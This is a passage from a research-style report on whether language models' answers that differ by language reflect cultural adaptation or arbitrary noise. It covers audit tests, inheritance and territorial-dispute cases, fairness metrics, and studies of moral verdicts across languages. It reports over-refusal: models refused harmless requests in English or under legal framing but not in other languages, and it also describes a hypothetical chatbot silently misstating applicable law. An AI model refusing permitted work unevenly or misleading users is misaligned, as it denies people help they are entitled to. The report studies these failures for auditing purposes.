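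Fit is also fairly easy to audit here. *LoCar* (2026) tests whether an in-car assistant keeps to its set level of formality. AI models acting as judges often confused two similar polite forms, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Adding a simple program that checks word endings raised agreement with human judges from 0.69 to 0.94.

The other checks matter only in unusual cases. An assistant that spoke formally to male drivers and casually to female drivers would fail the generality check, unless the drivers had asked for this. If the custom in some town were to speak to low-caste people the way people speak to children, an assistant that followed it would breach a shared limit against degrading people.

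A model's behaviour can be stable even when its wording varies. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) tested how three models adapted maths problems for pupils in seven languages. The models agreed on the kind of change to make in 62.5 per cent of cases, but on both the kind of change and the substitute in only 33.5 per cent. For Italian pupils, for example, one model might replace "Sarah" with "Giulia" and another with "Sofia". Both names are fine, and an auditor who counted this as inconsistency would record thousands of differences that don't affect people, making it hard to find the ones that do.

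### Inheritance under local law

Suppose a woman in Lyon, who has a brother and a sister, asks a chatbot in Arabic how much of her late father's estate she will inherit. CNUE (2025), which represents notaries across the European Union, explains in a handbook on successions that the law of the country where the dead person last habitually lived generally applies. People may instead choose the law of their nationality. If the father lived in Lyon and made no such choice, French law applies and the three children have equal claims. If he chose the law of a country where daughters receive half as much as sons, the woman's share could be smaller.

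The relevance test settles most of this case, because the answer depends on where the father lived and which law he chose, not on the language his daughter writes in. A chatbot that applied Islamic inheritance law because she wrote in Arabic would also fail the stability test, since her sister could ask the same question in French and get a different figure for the same estate.

For questions about Islamic inheritance, cultural fit means getting the law right, which models do unevenly. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about it. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 answered more than 90 per cent correctly. ALLaM and Fanar, from Saudi Arabia and Qatar respectively, answered fewer than half correctly, so local origin does not guarantee accuracy on local law. *MAWARITH* (2026) found a similar gap with a harder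 test, in which models had to identify the heirs, exclude relatives blocked by closer ones, and calculate each share. A commercial model scored about 90 per cent, and every open-source model scored below 50. Even a 90 per cent score leaves many families with a wrong answer about money, and they need a way to correct it.

Shared limits apply when the applicable law itself discriminates. According to *Public policy*, a commentary on the European rules, a court should be able to set aside a foreign law that gives daughters half as much as their brothers. But it is unclear whether the father must have been a citizen or resident of the court's country, or whether owning property there is enough. A good answer would state the foreign rule accurately and add that a French court might refuse to apply it. A chatbot that silently replaced the rule with a fairer one would mislead the daughter about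 what she can expect.

### A disputed border

Six countries dispute the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-4o assigned them to China when asked in Chinese, and to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese, English, Malay or Tagalog.

This difference fails the relevance and stability tests, because translating a question does not change who owns an island. More surprisingly, it also fails the fit test. Malaysia and the Philippines have their own claims, but the answers in Malay and Tagalog did not give those governments' positions. When the researchers gave the model English documents to consult, most of them neutral, its answer in Chinese changed to Vietnam, which a provider could hardly describe as respect for Chinese norms.

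*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tests factual and disputable questions separately, a division that helps in judging a chatbot's answers about contested islands. Who claims the islands and who occupies them are factual questions, and the answers should be the same in every language. Who ought to own them is disputable, and a chatbot can set out the rival claims without picking one.

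A model's answers can be stable across languages and still one-sided. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) scored models' positions on China's claims in the South China Sea in English and Chinese. All 11 models shifted in the same direction when the language changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash shifted least, from −1.73 to −1.91, so an auditor who checked only stability would have ranked it best, even though its average was the furthest from zero.

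A national law might require companies to present the government's claim as correct. Such a law is relevant to what the provider may publish in that country, but not to who owns the islands. The case would then depend on the tests of disclosure and limits, under which the provider would have to tell users that the law restricts its answer and could not present a disputed claim as settled.

### Refusals that differ by language

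People may ask for different things in different languages, so an auditor has to compare refusal rates on matched requests. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to complete the same 4,900 sentences in English and in Swahili. A typical sentence named a social group, followed by "is known for". The model refused 169 of the English requests and none of the Swahili ones. More than 60 per cent of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused nothing in either language.

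The generality test rules out cultural adaptation as a defence of GPT-5.2's behaviour. Generalising about race may be more sensitive in the United States than in East Africa, but many Kenyans use both Swahili and English, and switching to English does not mean they are in the United States. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng suspect that particular English words trigger the refusals, because companies do most of their safety training in English, but they could not inspect the model to confirm this. Machine translation also spoiled some of the Swahili sentences, although this seems unlikely to explain why the model refused none of them.

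Medical questions produced the opposite pattern. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused 1.5 per cent of questions in Swahili and 2 per cent in Zulu, compared with 0.44 per cent across nine languages. However, 2 per cent is only eight questions out of 400, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused almost none. Still, if Swahili speakers meet fewer refusals on one task and more on another, a Swahili norm about what machines should answer probably does not explain the difference.

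The clearest failure of generality comes from Switzerland, which has several official languages. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court could run on its own computers, using harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. Adding an introduction about a supreme court made Llama 3.1 8B refuse far more often in both French and German. With Apertus, a Swiss model, the effect was strong in French but much weaker in German, and the researchers checked by hand that the German answers complied. Switzerland's highest court works in both languages, so a clerk writing in German could get help with a request that Apertus refuses when a colleague on the same case makes it in French.

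A chatbot's refusals can legitimately differ between places where the law differs. It might decline to help someone buy a medicine online where that is illegal, and help where it is legal. The provider should name the law behind the refusal so that the user can check it. Being able to contest a response is especially important for refusals, because a clerk who is refused help in French has no reason to suspect that the same request in German would have worked.

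### Measuring when models differentiate

The checks work case by case, but an auditor also needs to know how often a model draws distinctions it should and how often it draws ones it shouldn't. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) measures both for social groups, using 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets of 2,000. Half the questions in each set warrant treating two groups differently, and half warrant treating them the same.

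For example, one question asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet in a costume contest with a cash prize: a Lakota tribal member, a white American, or neither. The answer key lists the white American. For a matching question about a tiara, it lists neither. Four of the sets are *descriptive*, with answers that depend on facts such as employment law or the share of Christians in two countries. The other four are *normative*, with answers that depend on a stated value, such as the view that exploiting another group's culture is harmful.

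Each question either warrants a difference or doesn't, and the model can choose one of two groups or "no difference", so there are six possible results. In the table, group 1 is the correct choice when the question warrants a difference, and each letter stands for the number of answers with that result.

| | Model chooses group 1 | Model chooses group 2 | Model chooses "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|
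| Question warrants a difference | *A* (correct) | *B* | *C* |
| Question warrants equal treatment | *D* | *E* | *F* (correct) |

Wang and colleagues calculate two scores from these numbers:

DiffAware = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*)

*DiffAware* (difference awareness) measures how often the model picks the right group on questions where groups should be treated differently. *CtxtAware* (contextual awareness) falls when the model differentiates between groups it should treat the same. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and random guessing gives about one third on each.

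Three invented models, each answering 1,000 questions of each kind, show why an auditor needs both scores.

| Invented model | *A* | *D* + *E* | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiates with some care | 700 | 300 | 700/1,000 = 0.70 | 700/1,000 = 0.70 |
| Differentiates almost everywhere | 950 | 800 | 950/1,000 = 0.95 | 950/1,750 = 0.54 |
| Never differentiates | 0 | 0 | 0/1,000 = 0 | 0/0, undefined |

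The model that differentiates almost everywhere looks best on DiffAware alone, although it draws 800 distinctions that it shouldn't. The model that never differentiates still gets half of the questions right. CtxtAware should also be read with DiffAware, because it leaves out *B*. A model that picked the wrong group in 500 of the questions warranting a difference, but made no other mistakes, would have a perfect CtxtAware of 1.

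### What the models of 2024 did

Most older fairness tests could not detect a model that never differentiates between groups. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 such tests and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups identically. In late 2024, they tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude families with their own questions. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either of the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models tended to score higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

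The researchers also tried four prompts that developers use to reduce bias, such as a request to ensure that the answer "is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". These lowered DiffAware in nearly every instance, with the main exception being the set about asylum claims. Some models that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither sex was when given the prompt. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences generally raised DiffAware on the normative questions but lowered CtxtAware, because the models also differentiated where they shouldn't.

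These models are now old, but the results still matter for anyone trying to fix cultural inconsistency with a general instruction. Telling a model to treat everyone alike may suppress adaptations that people need, such as giving different inheritance advice to families under different laws.

### Noticing a difference and acting on it

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes another explanation for low DiffAware scores. It argues that models can detect relevant differences but have difficulty detecting one and deciding what follows from it in a single step, so they apply the simpler rule of equal treatment instead.

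Their remedy has the model first decide whether group membership matters in the situation, using labels taken from John Rawls's principles of justice, and then answer the question. They tested this on the four normative sets with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and compared it with four other methods, such as having the model answer directly or showing it two worked examples first. The two-stage method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and set. On questions about affirmative action, the Chinese model GLM-5.1's score rose from 11.8 per cent when it answered directly to 79.1 per cent with the two-stage method. On questions about harmful assumptions, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 17.2 to 41.9 per cent.

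Zhang, Wang and colleagues also searched seven of the models for units whose activity was linked to each kind of judgement. Switching off the units linked to recognising differences lowered DiffAware by 14.2 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points for random units. When models answered directly, the units linked to equal treatment were more active than those linked to recognising differences in over 70 per cent of situations in six of the seven models. This supports the claim that the models have some capacity to recognise differences but do not use it by default.

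It is much less clear that the models can identify when a difference matters. With the two-stage method, GPT-5.6 Luna classified group membership as relevant in 96.7 per cent of the affirmative action questions, although it was relevant in only half. Its DiffAware rose from 76.8 to 89.7 per cent, but the share of all questions it got right fell from 60.4 to 51.9 per cent. It behaved much like the invented model that differentiates almost everywhere. Across the ten models, the two-stage method had the worst average CtxtAware rank of the five methods on both affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

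When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Luna the correct decision about whether group membership mattered, it got 85.9 per cent of the affirmative action questions right, so the main difficulty in that set is making that decision. But on the questions about harmful assumptions and offensive phrases, its results differed little whether the researchers supplied the correct decision or the opposite one.

In an earlier study, *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency to see differences too often. They asked Llama-3-8B only whether a correct answer required recognising a difference between groups. It answered yes for 88.6 per cent of questions, when 50.2 per cent warranted it. Training on worked explanations made the model more accurate but sometimes made its reasons worse. In one example, it correctly accepted that a Catholic diocese could prefer a Catholic as its director of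 religious education, but explained that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". The researchers then retrained the model on safer explanations, which removed most of the harmful reasoning without losing the gain in accuracy. The final model got 68.8 per cent of the questions right, compared with 39.0 per cent for the original. An auditor should therefore check a model's reasons as well as its answers, because a provider could not defend the explanation about Catholics to a forum, even though the answer was correct.

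### From social groups to cultures

All eight sets concern social groups, such as religions, races and genders. Four are explicitly about the United States, and Wang and colleagues think the other four probably reflect Western norms. Someone would therefore have to test whether their measure also works for cultures. Half of the new questions might compare two places with different customs, such as a town where families give the teacher tea and a town where they don't. The other half would compare places that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. DiffAware and CtxtAware would then help with the relevance check, but they could not show whether the provider had disclosed a difference or anyone could contest it.

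The hardest part of such a test would be writing the answer key. Even in medicine, where doctors everywhere share the same research, *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) found no benchmark that separates questions whose answers should be the same everywhere from questions whose answers may vary. Screening guidelines, for example, depend on the country, while how a drug works does not. Most multilingual tests translate the questions and keep the original answers. The paper describes a chatbot for women in India that lost marks because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

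Professionals disagree about which answers a test should count as correct. Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language or reflect the culture associated with each language. At least 75 per cent of anthropologists in each country preferred cultural adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65 per cent in Germany preferred consistency, while 57 per cent in the United States preferred adaptation.

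The survey made people choose between two positions, and neither is quite right. The answer should depend on which health system the patient uses, and the language of the question doesn't identify that. A question in Spanish may come from Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires. Bui and colleagues also found no study of whether consistent or adapted answers help patients more, which is the evidence that anyone writing an answer key would need most.

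## Whether the variation in current models is cultural or arbitrary

If a model's answers differ between English and Chinese because people's norms differ, the differences should be larger than those caused by rewording the question. They should also bring the answers closer to what people in each place think. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with opinion surveys and everyday moral dilemmas. Their results suggest that models have learned a good deal about national norms and can use that knowledge when asked. But most of the differences that appear when only the language changes do not seem to come from it.

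### Signal and noise

Researchers often measure a model's cultural leanings by giving it a survey written for people and comparing its answers with national averages. This works only if the model gives much the same answers each time. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this consistency in five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale, and changed only the layout. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its wording.

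Khan and colleagues compared the effect of these changes with the differences between countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, so a typical country was roughly that far from the average of all 15. Changing the layout often moved a model's answers by more than this. So if an auditor finds that a model's answers in two languages differ by 0.1, reversing the list of options might change the answers at least as much.

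Models were also unstable when they made decisions instead of answering surveys. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, then asked models to rate the versions. Requiring a model to explain its rating first had a large effect (0.770) when the letters differed in long-term or short-term thinking, and almost none (0.015) when they differed in attitudes to hierarchy. An employer could therefore change which style its screening tool rates higher by requiring explanations.

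Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that it valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones. Khan and colleagues also re-examined this result, comparing 11 countries in pairs. GPT-4o again rated the countries unequally when it had to favour one, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when that option was available.

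This weakens the claim that GPT-4o has a settled ranking of nationalities, but the forced choices could still cause harm. A system that has to decide which of two patients gets a hospital bed cannot answer "no preference", so an auditor should test it with the same options it will have when deployed.

A later study put a number on the noise for each model and question. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, such as how important God is and whether abortion is justifiable. They repeated each question with different random seeds, which change the model's chance choices of words. They also put it to each model under 30 sets of instructions, which varied in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in small details, such as "an average person" or "a typical individual". They then calculated

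noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models

Each σ is a standard deviation. The two in the numerator measure how much one model's answer varies with the seed and with the instructions, and the one in the denominator measures how much the models' average answers differ from each other. If the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 measurable combinations of model and question, or 42 per cent. Changing only the tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on a map of the world's values, which is comparable to the distance between some countries.

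The study measured signal as the spread between models, not between countries, and asked every question in English, so the 42 per cent is not the share of cultural differences that are noise. Adding the two kinds of noise together also makes the total look larger than it would be if they were independent. Nine of the 12 models were small, and their median ratio was 1.05, compared with 0.46 for the three commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratio exceeded 1 on only one question in ten. But when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, it changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings, although the changes were modest on a ten-point scale.

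*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) is more favourable. It compared six wordings and found that they added some variation, but the topic and the kind of population a model was simulating mattered more. These findings are compatible. A single answer, or a precise position on a map, may be mostly noise, while an average over many wordings still contains a pattern, though that pattern may not be cultural.

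### The language of the story and the language of reasoning

Some differences between languages do have a consistent direction. Li and colleagues, who reported the paternity case, tested 13 models from 2025 on 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and on 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. The models judged whether each narrator had acted wrongly, and most were more lenient in Chinese.

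An ordinary bilingual test compares an English story that the model reasons about in English with a Chinese story that it reasons about in Chinese. The story's language and the reasoning language change together, so the test cannot show which one made the difference. Li and colleagues therefore added the two mixed conditions and ran all four on nine of the models. The table gives the percentage of narrators in the Reddit stories that Ernie, a Chinese model, judged to be in the wrong.

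| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9 | 33.7 |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4 | 30.9 |

Let *Y*(*s*, *r*) be this percentage when the story is in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*, with *E* for English and *C* for Chinese. The effect of each language is the average change when it alone varies:

story effect = ½ ( |*Y*(*C*, *E*) − *Y*(*E*, *E*)| + |*Y*(*C*, *C*) − *Y*(*E*, *C*)| )

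reasoning effect = ½ ( |*Y*(*E*, *C*) − *Y*(*E*, *E*)| + |*Y*(*C*, *C*) − *Y*(*C*, *E*)| )

For Ernie, the story effect is the average of 2.5 and 2.8, or about 2.7 percentage points, and the reasoning effect is the average of 21.2 and 26.5, or about 23.9 points.

Ernie is an extreme case. Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points and a story effect of 3.5 on the Reddit stories, with nearly the same result on the Chinese stories. The percentages they list for each model instead imply about 11 and 7 points on the Reddit stories, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the reasoning language has the larger effect on either calculation. It also had the larger effect when the researchers translated the stories with Google Translate instead of a language model.

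The instruction to think as a native speaker may matter as much as the language itself. When told to reason in English, Ernie did so for only 37 per cent of the Reddit stories in Chinese, but its verdicts on those stories were slightly harsher than when both languages were English. If the language of its reasoning explained the whole difference, the verdicts should have been much more lenient. In the six models that nearly always followed the instruction, the effect of the reasoning language was smaller, at 5.2 points, compared with 3.5 points for the language of the story. Telling three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English reduced the changes in verdict by only 12 to 33 per cent, though this check used 30 stories.

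Averages can hide a good deal of inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 42.7 per cent of the Reddit narrators to be in the wrong when everything was in English and 44.8 per cent when everything was in Chinese, but its verdict changed for 15.6 per cent of the stories. This is its *flip rate*, the share of test cases in which a system's verdict changes when a stated condition, here the language, changes. The averages are close because the flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

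Changing the language of the Reddit stories had a similar hidden effect, flipping about 18 per cent of verdicts, as many as changing the reasoning language did. Reasoning in Chinese tended to make verdicts more lenient, while translating the story made some models harsher and others more lenient. If the models were adapting to one set of Chinese norms, one would expect their verdicts to shift more consistently in the same direction.

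Li and colleagues sort models by flip rate and by *sensitivity ratio*, the number of flips caused by the reasoning language divided by the number caused by the story language. They call a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 balanced, and check whether a model stays in the same range on both sets of stories.

| | Same pattern on both sets | Pattern changes between sets |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate below 21 per cent | *Coherent*: DeepSeek | *Context-sensitive*: Claude, Grok, GLM |
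| Flip rate of 21 per cent or more | *Unstable*: Ernie, Qwen, Nemotron, Magistral | *Volatile*: GPT-OSS |

The 21 per cent threshold is just the median of these nine models, and GPT-OSS falls exactly on it. The label "coherent" is also generous, since DeepSeek changed its verdict on up to 17.4 per cent of stories. The classification can help a provider find where its model's inconsistency arises, but it cannot show whether a flip is cultural, because a model that adapted perfectly to two cultures might have a high flip rate.

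The experiment has three limitations. It did not include an English story reworded in English, so it can't show how many verdicts would have flipped without a change of language. The reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long as the reasoning in English, measured in characters, and shorter reasoning went with more lenient verdicts, so some of the leniency may come from less deliberation. The translators also adapted some details. In one story, YouTube became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a text message became a WeChat link, from which a model could reasonably infer that the narrator lives in China. These changes affect comparisons between the English and Chinese stories, but not comparisons between reasoning languages, which use the same story.

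### Whether the shifts run towards local judgements

Some of the verdicts given in Chinese appeal to cultural norms that may not apply to the people being judged. In one Reddit story, a couple who have lost their home to medical debts move in with the wife's sister, who asks them to stop showering together. In English, a model's verdict was against the sister, for imposing an unnecessary rule on people under great stress. In Chinese, its verdict was in her favour, on the grounds that shared bathing "can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture". Nothing in the original story suggests that the family is Chinese, so even if the norm is real, applying it to them is an arbitrary inconsistency.

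In another case, the administrator of an online forum deletes every thread about a controversial public figure. The English answer called this censorship. The Chinese answer defended it on the grounds that social media management in China emphasises a "clean cyberspace", a reason that sounds more like government policy than custom.

A few explanations cannot show whether models generally move towards Chinese opinion, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that they do not. In the Chinese collection, the narrator is wrong in 50 per cent of cases according to the original answers. The 13 models gave that verdict in an average of about 33 per cent of cases in English and 29 per cent in Chinese. Twelve of the 13 were further from the human figure in Chinese than in English.

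However, the researchers derived the human figure by relabelling the "right" answers to multiple-choice questions, not by surveying Chinese opinion, so it depends partly on how they rewrote the questions. It is also only a total, so a model could condemn exactly half the narrators and still disagree with the Chinese answers about every one of them. The Reddit stories have no Chinese baseline, because the 53.6 per cent that the forum's users judged to be in the wrong reflects the views of whoever chose to comment on an English-language site. To find out whether the models adapt, researchers would need Chinese and English-speaking people to judge the same stories.

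Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, came closer to this. They tested 13 downloadable models, including recent ones from the Qwen and Gemma families, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of their four sets of dilemmas includes human judgements collected separately in each language. If models adapted to the speakers of each language, they should match each group's judgements about equally well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On dilemmas judged by Chinese annotators, the models matched those judgements slightly better when tested in Russian than in Chinese.

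The models may have scored low in Hindi because they are worse at understanding it, or because the Hindi dilemmas are harder to judge, so the scores do not prove that the models were applying somebody else's norms. But neither explanation would make the answers culturally adapted. If a model's verdicts often differ from those of Hindi speakers because it misread the questions, its provider could not defend them as respect for Hindi speakers.

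Farid and colleagues also tested whether people's values predicted the models' choices. For each dilemma, they used people's scores on a questionnaire about how important values such as care, loyalty and authority are to them. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of these values significantly predicted the models' choices. Care, which many psychologists regard as a nearly universal value, did not predict them in any of the six languages.

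One result does fit a cultural explanation. When another model classified the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning about consequences was the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty was. This agrees with earlier research on moral thinking in South Asia. But the models also matched people's judgements worst in Hindi, so a model may have learned a local way of arguing without the conclusions local people reach.

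Powdthavee's evidence that moral ratings follow the institutions people live under is weak. In the first of two experiments, which stated the institutional problem openly, the language of the question explained less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in ratings. In the second, which left the problem implicit, the correlation between moral and institutional distance was only 0.16 and not statistically significant. It rose to 0.52 when Powdthavee excluded Chinese, which he decided to do after seeing the results. Ratings in Hindi were also consistently more permissive than those in Bengali, although Bengali speakers have weaker institutions by his measures.

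Removing Chinese may be justified. Powdthavee suggests that Western-leaning training and Chinese censorship both make what models write in Chinese less reflective of the experience of people in China. But if he is right, a model's answers in Chinese are a poor guide to Chinese norms, which counts against the hope that models adapt to a culture when they switch to its language. The result for the other eight languages is worth testing again with the exclusion of Chinese planned in advance.

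### Asking a model to answer for a country

People who think the variation is partly cultural have better evidence from *cultural prompting*, which means telling a model which country's outlook to adopt. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed several GPT models on a map of the values of 107 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. According to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), naming a country reduced this bias but did not remove it. Khan and colleagues add that it failed for some countries and made the bias worse for others.

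Khan and colleagues had little success themselves when they told their five models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries would. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between the models' answers and the human ones was 6.14 times the distance between humans of different countries. The ratio was still 1.94 with a prompt that a program had optimised on half of the questions. On this measure, people from another country would on average be a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to answer as someone from that country.

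This comparison is probably too harsh. A country's answer to a survey question is an average of many people's answers, and these averages tend to cluster near the middle of the scale. A model picks one option, so it can be far from every country's average even if it picks the most popular answer in the country it is meant to represent. The large improvement from optimising the prompt also suggests that the models had learned more than the first prompt brought out. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the benefits of cultural prompting depend strongly on how the prompt is written, and that some countries remained difficult for some models.

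Models may also portray countries as more alike than they are. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) told ten American and Chinese models to answer a 24-question survey as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The survey, based on the work of the psychologist Geert Hofstede, scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The scores from the models' answers clustered near the middle of nearly every dimension, while the countries' real scores were much further apart.

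To allow for this, Sukiennik and colleagues calculated a *deviation ratio*, a country's distance from the global average divided by the distance between the models' portrayal of the country and its real scores. A ratio below 1 means that guessing the global average would have been more accurate than the models were. The United States had by far the highest ratio, at 1.99. China had 0.87 and Bangladesh 0.59, and 15 of the 20 countries were below 1.

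These ratios are less precise than they look. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) points out that each score in Hofstede's survey includes a constant that the researcher chooses, so the distance between a model's scores and a country's published scores depends on that choice. The ranking of countries is therefore doubtful. The crowding of the portraits is more certain, because adding the same constant to every portrait leaves the gaps between them unchanged. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) also found that models compress the differences between countries, but it tested only tiny models, such as GPT-2, which differ greatly from those people use today.

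The best recent evidence for the cultural reading comes from Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, in seven languages and for 13 countries, and compared four kinds of prompt. Let *B* be a model's answer in English when the prompt does not mention a country, *R* its answer to one of the four prompts, and *H* the answers that people in the matching group gave. Writing *d* for the distance between two answers on a scale from 0 to 1, they calculated

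directional alignment = *d*(*B*, *H*) − *d*(*R*, *H*)

A positive result means the prompt moved the model towards the people concerned, and a negative result means it moved the model away.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the local language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User says which country they are from | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
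| Model answers as if it were from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Model predicts how someone from the country would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language moved the four models' answers by between 0.105 and 0.137 on average, but three of the models ended up slightly further from that language's speakers, as one would expect if most of the variation between languages were arbitrary. Asking for a prediction brought all four models closer, and reduced the distance by about a fifth for GPT-5.4. The distance could not have reached zero, because a model gives a single answer and people's answers vary.

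Moving towards the global average could produce some of this improvement. If a model's answers are unusually secular, making them slightly more religious will bring them closer to those of people in Egypt, India and Kenya, even if the model has learned nothing about any of these countries. But GPT-5.4 also ranked the countries by religiosity in broadly the right order, with the Arabic-speaking countries well above the world average and China, Canada and Britain well below it.

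It did much worse on trust in institutions, where it overestimated trust in India and missed the high trust that people in China report. The models also gained little or nothing for Britain, Canada and the United States, where people's answers were already closer to the models' defaults. The models seem to have learned the broad contrasts that people often write about, and to have learned finer ones less well. A provider therefore should not assume that a model that does well on questions about religion also understands how people in the same country regard their courts. Khan and colleagues similarly found that, for both people and models, a country's scores on one or two of Hofstede's dimensions do little to predict its scores on the rest.

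A local model was not necessarily better. On questions in Arabic about Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, asking for a prediction moved all four larger models closer to people's answers but moved the small Emirati model Jais slightly further away.

These results distinguish what a model has learned from how it behaves by default. If someone asks GPT-5.4 what people in Jordan think about God, its prediction will reflect real differences. If someone asks it for moral advice in Arabic, there is little reason to assume it uses this knowledge. The models also adapted less when the user simply mentioned a country than when the models had to make a prediction. Adapting less may be appropriate, since a Jordanian who asks for advice may not want the average Jordanian's opinion.

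Variation on some subjects does follow local opinion without any cultural prompting. Chupilkin collected models' answers about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, and they roughly matched public opinion where people speak each language. But a difference that matches local opinion is not necessarily a cultural adaptation, because who started a war does not depend on the language of the question.

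### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies compares everything that matters at once. In a better experiment, people in each country would judge the same several hundred cases, similar to that of the teacher and the box of tea. Some of these people should be bilingual and judge half of the cases in each language, since language can affect people's verdicts too. Researchers would then give the same cases to models many times, changing one thing at a time. Cultural variation would produce different results from arbitrary variation.

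| What changes | If the model adapts to culture | If the variation is arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording, in the same language | The verdict rarely flips | The verdict flips often |
| Only the language, with the people's home stated | Flips are no more common than after rewording | Flips are more common than after rewording, or equally common because both are frequent |
| Only the people's home | The verdict moves towards the judgements of people who live there | The verdict stays put or moves in some other direction |
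| Only the custom, in an unnamed town | The verdict changes as it does for a real town with that custom | The verdict changes only when the prompt names a real place |

The last comparison would catch a model that relies on stereotypes. If it lets a teacher accept tea in a named Chinese town, but not in an unnamed town where every family gives tea, it is responding to the name rather than the custom. A model might also adapt in some kinds of case and vary arbitrarily in others, so the researchers should report results for each kind separately.

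As with the questions behind DiffAware, about half of the cases should call for the same verdict in both countries. The researchers should also check that a model's answers for Egypt are closer to Egyptians' judgements than to Mexicans', to rule out a drift towards the global average. The models should write advice as well as choose between options, because Bravansky and colleagues found that a model that almost always picks a side on a survey may not take one in an editorial.

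Collecting the human judgements would be the most expensive part, though government bodies that already test models jointly in several languages might share the cost. The researchers should publish how opinions divide in each place, not just the majority view.

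## How developers and governments handle local versions of AI systems

Few countries can build a leading AI model, so most governments that want one with a local character have to ask a foreign company to adapt its own. In February 2026, OpenAI published a policy on how it would do this. Governments had told the company that they wanted to build "sovereign AI" with it, and that translating ChatGPT into their language was not enough. In the policy, OpenAI promises both to adapt its systems to each country and to hold them all to one public set of rules.

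### What a local version of ChatGPT may change

OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods, and is exploring pilots with other countries. The rules for these versions come from the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave.

Some of the rules are red lines that bind every deployment. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) forbids any use of the models for serious harms such as genocide, human trafficking or mass surveillance, to manipulate people, or to erode participation in civic life. It also commits the company to protecting users' privacy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared this text with the October 2026 version and found the red lines unchanged.

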